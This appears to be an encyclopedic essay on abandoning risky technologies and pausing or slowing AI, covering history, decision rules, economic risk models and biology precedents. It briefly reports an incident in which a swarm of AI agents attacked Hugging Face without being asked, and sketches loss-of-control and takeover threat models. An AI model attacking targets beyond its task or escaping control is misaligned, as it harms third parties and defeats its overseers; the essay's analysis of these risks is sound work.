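# Abandoning Risky Technologies and Restricting AI under Great-Power Competition

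## What it means to give up a technology, and why AI raises the question

To abandon, or relinquish, a technology is to decide not to develop or use it despite being able to, at least partly because of its risks. The United States did this with biological weapons in 1969, when President Nixon ended their development without waiting for any other country to do the same. The computer scientist Bill Joy held up this decision as a model in Wired (2000). The reasoning, he explained, was that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy for others to copy, so a country that invents them adds to the threats against itself.

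The United States did not give up the atomic bomb when its original reason for building one disappeared. The project began out of fear that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first, and after Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of the physicists thought the work should perhaps stop. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory at Los Alamos, argued for continuing. Joy suspects that momentum mattered more than the reasons Oppenheimer gave, since the first test was only weeks away.

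Societies keep and regulate most risky technologies. Since 2023, a growing number of scientists and politicians have argued that regulation will not be enough for the most advanced artificial intelligence, and that some of it should be delayed or never built.

### Kinds of restraint

"Giving up" a technology can mean several different decisions. A moratorium is a halt intended to be temporary, usually until a stated condition is met. In a phase-out, a government withdraws a technology already in use, on a schedule that gives users time to find substitutes, as many did with leaded petrol. A ban on a use forbids one application of a technology without restricting the others. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the use of chlorine as a weapon but allows its use in water treatment.

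Failure to invest can look the same from outside, even if nobody judged the technology dangerous. Matthijs Maas recalls in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on Verfassungsblog, that in the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, dropped a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing. That was a change of priorities, but in other cases the reasons were mixed. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, were abandoned because of both risk and cost.

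Maas thinks that people undercount restraint. They remember weapons that were built but mostly overlook those that were only proposed, and when a state held back out of caution, later readers tend to assume that the technology would never have worked. The point is fair, but restraint can also be overcounted. His long list of technologies that states deliberately dropped includes French hovertrains, whose abandonment he attributes to conflicts of interest among the state elite. A reader who wants precedents for stopping something *because it is dangerous* has to exclude many of the list's entries.

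It also matters who decides on the restraint. One actor may choose it alone, as the United States did when it renounced biological weapons in 1969. Several may agree on it, as states did in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Or outsiders may impose it, as the United States does with export controls on advanced chips, which hold back Chinese AI developers without their agreement. The same restraint can fit more than one of these categories. A federal law against training certain models would be a unilateral choice by the United States but would be imposed on OpenAI. Arguments about feasibility often overlook these differences. Even if a company shows that it cannot stop alone, it has not shown that a rule stopping its competitors too would be unworkable.

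### From Butler to the calls of 2026

The proposal to give up thinking machines predates the machines themselves. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, under the name Cellarius, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand. He argued that machines were developing far faster than animals ever had, that people were giving them more power to regulate themselves every day, and that machines would eventually treat humans as humans treat horses and dogs. He called for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. The letter is partly a joke (Butler imagines a fertile union between two steam engines), but it already answers the standard objection that giving up the technology is impossible. Butler wrote that if anyone said the machines could not be destroyed, this would prove that human servitude to them had begun.

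Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, revived the idea in earnest in his Wired essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He worried about genetics, nanotechnology (the engineering of matter atom by atom) and robotics because the products of all three might one day copy themselves. He first considered defences, such as the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for a kind of immune system made of tiny machines to guard the biosphere. Joy answered that nothing could stop such a system from attacking the biosphere itself. He saw relinquishment as the remaining option, and by this he meant limiting both products and the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

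Joy saw that checking compliance would be the hard part, and wrote that it gets harder as forbidden activity becomes harder to tell from legitimate activity. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology had been fairly easy to separate, and nuclear tests left radioactivity that outsiders could measure. His three fields had no such clear division, and companies would pursue them everywhere, so inspectors would need access on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets.

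The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, shared Joy's view of the dangers but rejected his remedy. He argued that giving up a whole field means giving up its treatments for cancer and other diseases along with its weapons. A broad field such as nanotechnology is also the combined result of many separate efforts at miniaturisation, so no one could cancel it as a single project. Any company or country that stepped out would commit what he called "economic suicide". A broad ban would also push the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

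He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead, which means giving up particular dangerous uses or lines of research while the rest of the field continues. His example was a guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute that nanotechnologists should not build anything that can replicate itself in a natural environment. Another rule would require self-replicating devices to get their instructions from a secure central server rather than carry them. Regulation, technical defences and police surveillance would address the remaining risks. He thought he and Joy disagreed only about granularity, meaning how much of a technology a society can and should give up at once.

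Two of Kurzweil's arguments are weaker for AI than they seem. His claim that work on an abandoned technology would go underground is strong for pathogens that a college laboratory could make, but weaker for anything that needs an enormous industrial plant. He was also reassured by computer viruses, because he estimated their damage at well under 0.1% of the benefit of the networks they infect. But people could learn from each virus because none was catastrophic. Kurzweil granted that computer viruses lack the lethal potential of the other dangers, and replied that a deadlier threat would draw a stronger response. We can't test that prediction against the history of computer viruses.

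Relinquishment was a marginal position in the debate over AI for two decades. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. They listed five kinds of societal response: doing nothing, regulating, integrating the systems into society, merging with them, and relinquishing the research. They did not include relinquishment among the proposals they found most promising.

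That changed with ChatGPT and its successors. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The letter did not object to AI development in general. It listed human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and research that makes pathogens more dangerous as precedents for such a pause. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, but no leading laboratory paused.

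The next demand, in October 2025, went further. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* announced a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The institute counted almost 65,000 signatories, including eight Nobel laureates and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The proposed ban is formally a moratorium because it sets conditions for ending, but it would amount to abandonment if nobody ever met them.

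In 2026 some of the developers began supporting a slowdown. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, argued for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had thought that the 2023 pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones. He changed his mind because AI systems were beginning to speed up the building of their successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. But he stressed that pacing does not mean a halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argued that authoritarian states must not build the technology first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if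 it ever came to think that they could not.

Amodei announced modest measures with the sequel. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on better models, though he recommends 60 to 90 days as a general rule, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each threshold, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

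People who want AI development stopped consider this far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow down a little when he ought to stop the car. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders are pushing a bill that combines abandonment with a moratorium. It would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until federal safeguards exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* reported that even Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable.

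Amodei's argument for slowing down is not in itself a reason against a longer stop. If present models offer as much insight as he believes, researchers could study them for five years instead of one. He limits the slowdown for other reasons, above all because rivals would not wait.

### Training, running and chips

What a government or company could stop depends on how developers make AI. A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. In training, computers repeatedly feed the model huge quantities of text and other data, measure the error in its output, and adjust the weights to reduce it. Later stages of training reward good answers and completed tasks. Running the model, or inference, uses the weights without changing them to answer a question or carry out a task. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, costs hundreds of millions of dollars or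 more, while a single answer may cost cents.

Training is expensive mostly because of the amount of arithmetic it takes. By 2025, training runs for the largest models had reached 10^26 operations. A specialised AI chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,000 years, to complete such a run alone. A hundred thousand of these chips would need under two weeks at full speed, but they never reach full speed, so in practice the run would take about a month. The chips can share the work because it consists largely of multiplications that can be done at the same time, but they must constantly exchange results, so companies wire them together in data centres that draw as much electricity as a city. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones.

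Few organisations can pay for a frontier training run. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI; in China they include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Joy had warned that ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining or refining. That is only partly true of frontier training, because the ideas spread freely but a run needs scarce hardware in large buildings. Many proposals therefore use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which rules apply.

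Once training ends, Joy's worry applies in full again, because the weights are a file. Sotala and Yampolskiy observed that even if the first such systems were expensive to develop, their owners could copy them cheaply, and several developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish weights for anyone to download. A limit on training has to cover a few companies, whereas a limit on running may have to cover everyone who has the file and enough chips to use it. Training and running are also becoming harder to separate, since running models now help write the software and plan the experiments behind the next ones. Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts running a model for that one purpose, which is close to what Kurzweil had in mind.

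### The risks at issue

The easiest risk to picture is misuse, in which someone uses a model to break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their makers' intentions and people cannot stop them. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe two routes to it: people could hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer do without the systems, or AI could improve or multiply so suddenly that nobody has time to react. Neither requires malice, since a powerful system that was indifferent to human survival could be enough. The July incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, showed the behaviour on a small scale and did minimal damage. Amodei fears that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, but this is an extrapolation from that incident.

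Military instability is the third concern. Automated forces on two sides could escalate faster than commanders can intervene, much as automated trading contributed to the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead might also strike or sabotage first. These concerns call for different kinds of restraint. Limits on who may run a model help against misuse but do little about loss of control. A country that holds back alone may leave the military danger unchanged or make it worse.

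Amodei's three reasons against stopping correspond to three features that set AI apart from the weapons that Nixon gave up. One is that the risk is in dispute. Nobody doubted in 1969 that anthrax kills, whereas the worst outcomes predicted for AI have never happened, and estimates of their likelihood vary widely. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, while others have dismissed the danger altogether. Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that expertise in the field does not make forecasts of AGI reliable, which is a reason to doubt confident claims on either side.

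AI also has uses almost everywhere, whereas germ weapons had no paying customers. It is becoming a general-purpose technology, which means that, like electricity, it spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Societies have never permanently given up such a technology. AI developers also have something to sell at every stage of development. Maas notes in the Verfassungsblog essay that unilateral restraint came more easily when a technology took a long time to become a working product and made no money in the meantime.

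The last feature is rivalry between the United States and China. Both expect military and economic gains from AI, and each has reason to fear what the other would do with a lead. Joy saw such a race as perhaps the greatest risk, because it is very hard to end once it begins.

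## How a risk assessment becomes a decision to stop

A government deciding whether to stop a dangerous technology has to go through five steps: identify the hazard, estimate how likely and how large the harm is, judge whether that risk is acceptable, choose a policy instrument, and enforce it. Value judgments enter at every step, even the first two, which look more like science than politics.

### From hazard to enforcement

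Identifying a hazard means working out how harm could come about, and experts sometimes miss a hazard altogether. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing. The fallout killed people (the number is disputed) and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. More careful estimates of the risks the designers had identified would not have helped, because they had not identified this one.

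Assessors also have to decide which harms count. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers only human extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a wider range of harms, including disinformation that damages democracy, mass unemployment and cyberattacks. These economists could agree on every forecast and still be assessing different risks.

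Assessors can estimate the probability of familiar harms, such as road deaths, by counting past cases. No AI catastrophe has happened, so for AI they have to rely on opinion. Acemoglu and Lensman took the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, about 10%, and doubled it to allow for lesser disasters. Jones tried annual extinction risks of 1% and 2%, and wrote that these values are "completely made up".

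Whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on who bears it. Jones points out that extra income is worth more to poor people, who should therefore be more willing than the rich to gamble for much higher living standards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, similarly argues that the old and the sick have more reason to accept risk, because they may not live to see the benefits of a slower, safer path. A government has to decide how to weigh these people's interests against those of the young and comfortable, and it can't settle that by measurement.

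The choice of policy depends on how well regulators can tell dangerous uses from harmless ones. A uniform tax on AI would slow its spread, but Acemoglu and Lensman show that the tax cannot change the order in which industries adopt AI. This is a problem when the most harmful use is also among the most profitable, as disinformation might be for social media platforms. For such cases they suggest a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk industries use the technology freely but bars high-risk ones from using it until a set date. This is close to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, but with a time limit.

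Problems with enforcement can undo the earlier steps. Bostrom warns that a pause on AI might backfire. Work could move underground, as Kurzweil also warns, or an exemption for national security could shift it from civilian to military laboratories. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so AI could advance suddenly when it ends. A pause that comes too early might also leave people unwilling to try another when they need one. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes, and most of them count against badly designed pauses more than against pausing itself. But given these possibilities, an assessor should compare the technology's risks with those of the ban a government could actually enforce, which may be much easier to evade than the ban as written.

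### Three rules for deciding

The standard rule in economics is to compare expected costs and benefits. The decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. The best argument for this rule is that it includes the harm of going without a technology. People die when a cure arrives ten years late, just as they do in an accident, and a rule based only on accidents would leave out the deaths caused by delay.

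The main objection is that nobody has the numbers for an unprecedented catastrophe, and the answer may depend entirely on them. Averages are also a problem because someone who takes many small gambles can expect the wins to make up for the losses, but no later win can make up for extinction. The usual version of the rule treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equal to a 10% chance that everyone dies. Jones assumes this too but grants that many people consider the chance of extinction worse, which would justify more caution than his results suggest.

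The precautionary principle is meant for cases where these numbers are missing. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This version is milder than the principle's reputation suggests, since it doesn't require bans. Stronger versions require developers to prove that a technology is safe before proceeding, much as the 2025 statement on superintelligence does. The best defence of the principle is that harm often can't be proved until it happens, and that the companies best placed to find proof have a financial interest in not looking for it.

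The main objection comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle is paralysing because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Strict testing of medicines, for example, protects patients from harmful drugs, but other patients die while they wait for good ones. In his view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice the dangers of a new technology and overlook the dangers of doing without it. Sunstein still favoured special precautions against catastrophes, as long as the precautions do not create comparable risks of their own. His objection is weaker against the Rio version, which requires measures to be cost-effective and therefore requires some comparison of what they cost with what they achieve.

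The last rule concerns decisions that nobody can undo. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when the benefits of preserving it are uncertain. A developer can build later but cannot restore the wilderness once it is gone. If people will learn more about its value in the meantime, preserving it now has an extra benefit, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. This is the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible step. The rule is attractive because it requires only uncertainty, irreversibility and a prospect of learning, not pessimism or a dislike of risk. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, treats it as an adjustment to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

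Hanemann (1985) explained in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. But if researchers learn about AI mainly by building and using it, a halt may teach them little. The OECD adds that a policy's costs can also be irreversible. People who die of a disease while a government waits for better information do not benefit from that information.

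### An illustration with one decision-maker

To illustrate these rules with invented numbers, suppose that the world as it is has a value of 100. A new technology would raise this to 125 if it succeeds, and a catastrophe would reduce it to 0. If the probability of catastrophe is p, going ahead is worth (1 − p) × 125 on average, which is more than 100 only if p is below 25/125, or 20%. A lone decision-maker who follows the expected-value rule should therefore go ahead below 20% and refuse above it.

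Now suppose that the risk is equally likely to be 0 or 30%, and the decision-maker doesn't know which. The average risk is 15%, so going ahead now has an expected value of 0.85 × 125 = 106.25, which is better than staying at 100. But suppose research could reveal the true risk. If it is 0, the decision-maker would go ahead and get 125. If it is 30%, going ahead would be worth only 87.5, so they would stay at 100. The expected value of waiting is the average of 125 and 100, or 112.5, which is 6.25 more than going ahead now. Waiting is better only if the delay loses less than that.

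Waiting has this value only if the research might change the decision. If the higher risk were 18% instead of 30%, going ahead would be worth 102.5 even in the bad case. The decision-maker would go ahead whatever the research found, so waiting for it would be pointless.

The value of 0 for a catastrophe is also a choice. Someone who counts the generations who would never live, as well as everything people have now, might put extinction at −400, which lowers the highest acceptable risk from 20% to under 5%. The comparison also changes if a rival would go ahead anyway, because refusing then no longer secures the 100.

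### How much risk economic growth could justify

Jones applied the expected-value rule to AI. In his simpler model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but each year of using it carries a fixed risk of human extinction. Society decides how many years to run it. Another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where g is the growth rate, δ is the annual risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A typical American estimate values a year of life at about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6.

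With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, society should run the AI until v reaches 10, which happens eventually because v rises as people get richer and value their lives more. With a risk of 2%, society should stop when v reaches 5, but v is already 6, so society should never start the AI. Jones made up the 1% figure, and doubling it changes the result from decades of use to none.

Even at a risk of 1%, the result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. Jones found that with γ at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, during which consumption would grow 55-fold and the total risk of extinction would be one in three. With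 γ at 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%.

Jones then built a second model, in which society faces the whole risk at once when it adopts AI. He calculated the highest risk worth taking under several assumptions about the benefits. In the most extreme case, AI immediately makes consumption infinite. He also considered AI halving the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

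| Benefit of AI | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and doubled lifespans | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption and doubled lifespans | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite consumption justifies only slightly more risk than 10% growth does, because both bring people close to the ceiling on utility. Longer lives justify much more risk, because people can trade a lower death rate directly against a chance of dying by extinction. Jones finds the results for γ near 1 unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses higher values, so the columns for 2 and 3 deserve more weight.

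Giving more weight to the future makes society more cautious if AI leaves lifespans unchanged, but less cautious if AI doubles them. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% in the first case and rises from 30.4% to 91% in the second. Jones explains that the risk rises because every future generation would enjoy the longer lives. In his simpler example, the same number of people are born each year and the future counts as much as the present. Doubling lifespans then doubles the number of people alive at any time, and a utilitarian would accept a 50% risk of extinction to achieve it. Anyone who doubts that a world with twice as many people is twice as good can reject this conclusion without disputing any fact about AI.

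### How fast to adopt a technology that may prove harmful

In Jones's models, waiting achieves nothing, because the risk never changes and nobody learns more about it. Learning is central to Acemoglu and Lensman's model. They assume a 20% chance that AI will lead to a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. It would cost each industry using AI between one and five times its output, and half of those industries would be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years.

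One paper calculates how fast AI should spread through an economy that would grow by 2% a year without it. AI should take about 40 years to reach every industry if it raises growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

Two things explain the surprising result that a better technology should spread more slowly. The first is the assumption that damage grows with AI's capabilities, so a more productive AI also causes a worse disaster. The second is that when output grows almost as fast as people discount the future, most of the benefit lies far ahead, so a short delay gives up little of it. Industries where the damage would be smaller than the output from AI should instead adopt it sooner if it grows faster, though still gradually. Left alone, companies would adopt AI too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

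Some of this slowness comes from assumptions that have little to do with danger. The model assumes that AI starts out no better than the technology it replaces, so there is initially nothing to gain by switching. Its formula implies that no industry should adopt AI for roughly the first 18 years in the slower-growth case. The model also assumes that AI improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. A moratorium on training would stop much of that improvement, so the model supports slow deployment better than it supports a halt to development.

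Hanemann's point about learning also applies to Acemoglu and Lensman, who assume that society learns about the danger equally fast however many industries use AI. They acknowledge that early use might add to the risk, or that it might teach people more, which would be a reason to experiment in a few industries first.

### How long to delay superintelligence

Bostrom reaches the conclusion most favourable to going ahead. He considers only the interests of people alive today and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. Medicine developed with its help might keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If p is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater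 than 40, so p must be below 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then allows for delay, during which researchers make the technology safer while people continue to die of other causes. The next table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, for the case where safety work reduces the remaining risk by 10% a year. Each row adds an assumption to those in the row above.

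| Assumptions | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years count less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life is twice as good afterwards | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Even on assumptions that favour speed, Bostrom finds that a 50% risk justifies a delay of years. The case for permanent abandonment depends heavily on the discount rate. If the initial risk is 50% and safety never improves, people who count all years equally should launch at once, while people who discount the future at 3% a year should never launch.

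Bostrom favors developing the technology quickly and then pausing before deployment, often for months or a few years. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. Amodei relied on a similar idea when he objected to the 2023 pause on the grounds that researchers could learn little from models that weak. The idea is plausible, but Bostrom assumes the burst of rapid progress in his model, and his plan requires developers to stop just when they have the most valuable product in history. When he adds safety tests, the best launch date depends on the results. Developers should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, as in the illustration above. He stresses that tests are useful only if decision-makers will act on bad results.

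In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström called the position of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent in present circumstances. A reader on the forum LessWrong complained that the paper's calculation leaves out almost every moral and practical problem, and predicted that people would quote it as a general case for speed. Bostrom replied that he does not claim that counting only existing people is the correct view. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated view, and worth studying separately. That is reasonable, but a calculation that counts only existing people cannot settle whether to build superintelligence, because many people's strongest reason for caution is the loss of all future generations.

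### Why the models disagree

Much of the gap between these results comes from different assumptions about life extension. If superintelligence only doubled the 40 years that people have left, Bostrom's 97% would fall to 50%, the same figure as in Jones's example of doubled lifespans. The increase from 50% to 97% comes from assuming that lives would become 35 times longer. Acemoglu and Lensman count only economic output, not longer lives, which helps explain why they recommend such slow adoption.

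It therefore matters whether people need superintelligence to get the medicine. Bostrom accepts that it might make sense to wait 50 years for safety to improve if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence. Someone who expects narrower AI systems to deliver most of the medical benefits can accept his reasoning and still want to stop short of superintelligence.

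The models also differ in whose lives are at stake. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, an earlier analysis from the Effective Altruism Forum, found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even higher risks. This is worrying because the people who decide when to launch may be closer to selfish than impartial.

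The best length of delay also depends on how fast safety improves. Bostrom tries rates of safety progress from 0 to 99% a year. With an initial risk of 50% and no discounting, the best delay is zero if safety improves by 1% a year, 9.4 years if it improves by 10%, and 1.7 years if it improves by 90%. A long delay is worthwhile only at rates in between, because waiting achieves too little when progress is very slow and a short wait is enough when it is very fast. For anyone deciding on a moratorium, the rate of safety progress therefore matters about as much as the probability of catastrophe, which is the focus of public argument about AI.

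All these calculations of the best policy assume a single planner who can stop or start the technology at will. Bostrom concedes that no such planner exists and warns that the ideal date may be out of reach, or reachable only by methods that risk making the timing much worse.

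## Deciding before harm has been shown

Governments often have to decide about a technology before anyone can estimate the probabilities that Jones and Bostrom use in their models. Opponents of regulation then object that nobody has demonstrated the danger, which can mean different things. The harm may not have happened yet, although scientists agree on how it could. The theory behind the warning may be in dispute. Or experts may accept that a disaster is possible but have no agreed way of saying how likely it is.

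People have raised all of these objections about AI. Eden (2016) complained in *The Singularity Controversy* that critics who dismissed the whole subject as apocalyptic fantasy often attacked the plots of films rather than the arguments of researchers. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more carefully in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimates of the risk from AGI are meaningless because there are no past cases to check them against.

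These objections require different evidence. A laboratory can test whether a modified bacterium survives outside a test tube, but no experiment can show how often civilisations survive building superintelligence. There may therefore never be an agreed probability for those who refuse to act without one.

Waiting also makes a technology harder to change, as the British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can easily change it but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and jobs depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge recommended choosing options that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem.

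At least three times since 1970, some biologists have asked their colleagues to hold back before anyone was known to have been hurt.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biochemists learned to cut DNA from one species and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, at Stanford, was doing this with genes from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, warned him about what might happen if the genes got into *E. coli*, a bacterium that laboratories use constantly and that lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put his molecules into bacteria, but he postponed the work because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

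Others went ahead, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it still worked. The next year, in a letter to *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They asked only for caution in experiments with DNA from animals themselves.

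The letter's signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments. But nobody disputed that *E. coli* lives in people and exchanges genes with bacteria that cause disease. It was still unknown whether the new molecules would do any harm, and the letter included a plan for finding out. The signatories asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the next year.

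Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine records that all of them observed the halt. It lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers to advise them and 16 journalists to report on the discussion. They agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the work under strict rules.

The NIH guidelines, issued in July 1976, matched the precautions to the type of experiment. Laboratories ranged from P1, which required only ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. For riskier work, scientists also had to use a strain of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. At the strictest level, they had to check this by feeding the bacteria to animals. Containment gave scientists an option between carrying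 on as before and giving up the experiments.

Congress considered several bills to control the research but passed none. The NIH hardly needed a law, because it funded the vast majority of the projects and could withhold the money. It had also written the guidelines so that it could amend them. Within a few years researchers found that the dangers were minimal, and from 1978 the NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages.

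A critic could call the halt a false alarm. Berg later thought that the early caution had helped the field by reassuring the public, but he was hardly a neutral judge. Even if the alarm was false, the halt sacrificed little. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) noted in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that the new techniques had no practical application yet, although they expected many. Boyer and Cohen, who invented gene cloning, signed the 1974 letter even though they were not on the committee planning the conference, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. In 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech to sell products made with the technique. Had the letter come a few years later, the signers would also have been asking companies and their investors to stop.

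The agreement also covered only scientists. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that individual scientists organised Asilomar, whereas states negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month later. Peer pressure and the threat of losing a grant can restrain a university biologist, but they have much less effect on a company with its own money and none on an army.

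### Heritable genome editing

When a scientist edits the DNA of an early embryo, the child who grows from it can pass the changes on to later generations. CRISPR, a technique introduced in 2012, made such editing far easier. The paper *Trust in Science* compares this episode with the 1970s and describes the same sequence of events in both: scientists talked informally, published a call for a ban on certain uses, and then held a large conference.

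This time one scientist, He Jiankui, ignored the warnings. In November 2018, he announced in China that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

In March 2019, *Adopt a Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing*, by Eric Lander, Berg and 16 others, appeared in the journal Nature. It proposed that countries promise that nobody would create children from edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Laboratory research could continue as long as nobody implanted the embryos. David Baltimore, who had joined Berg in signing the 1974 letter calling for a halt, had chaired an international summit on the subject in 2018. Its organisers condemned He Jiankui's experiment but wanted to define a path towards responsible trials. Berg and Baltimore both thought that He Jiankui had acted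 irresponsibly, but they disagreed about a moratorium.

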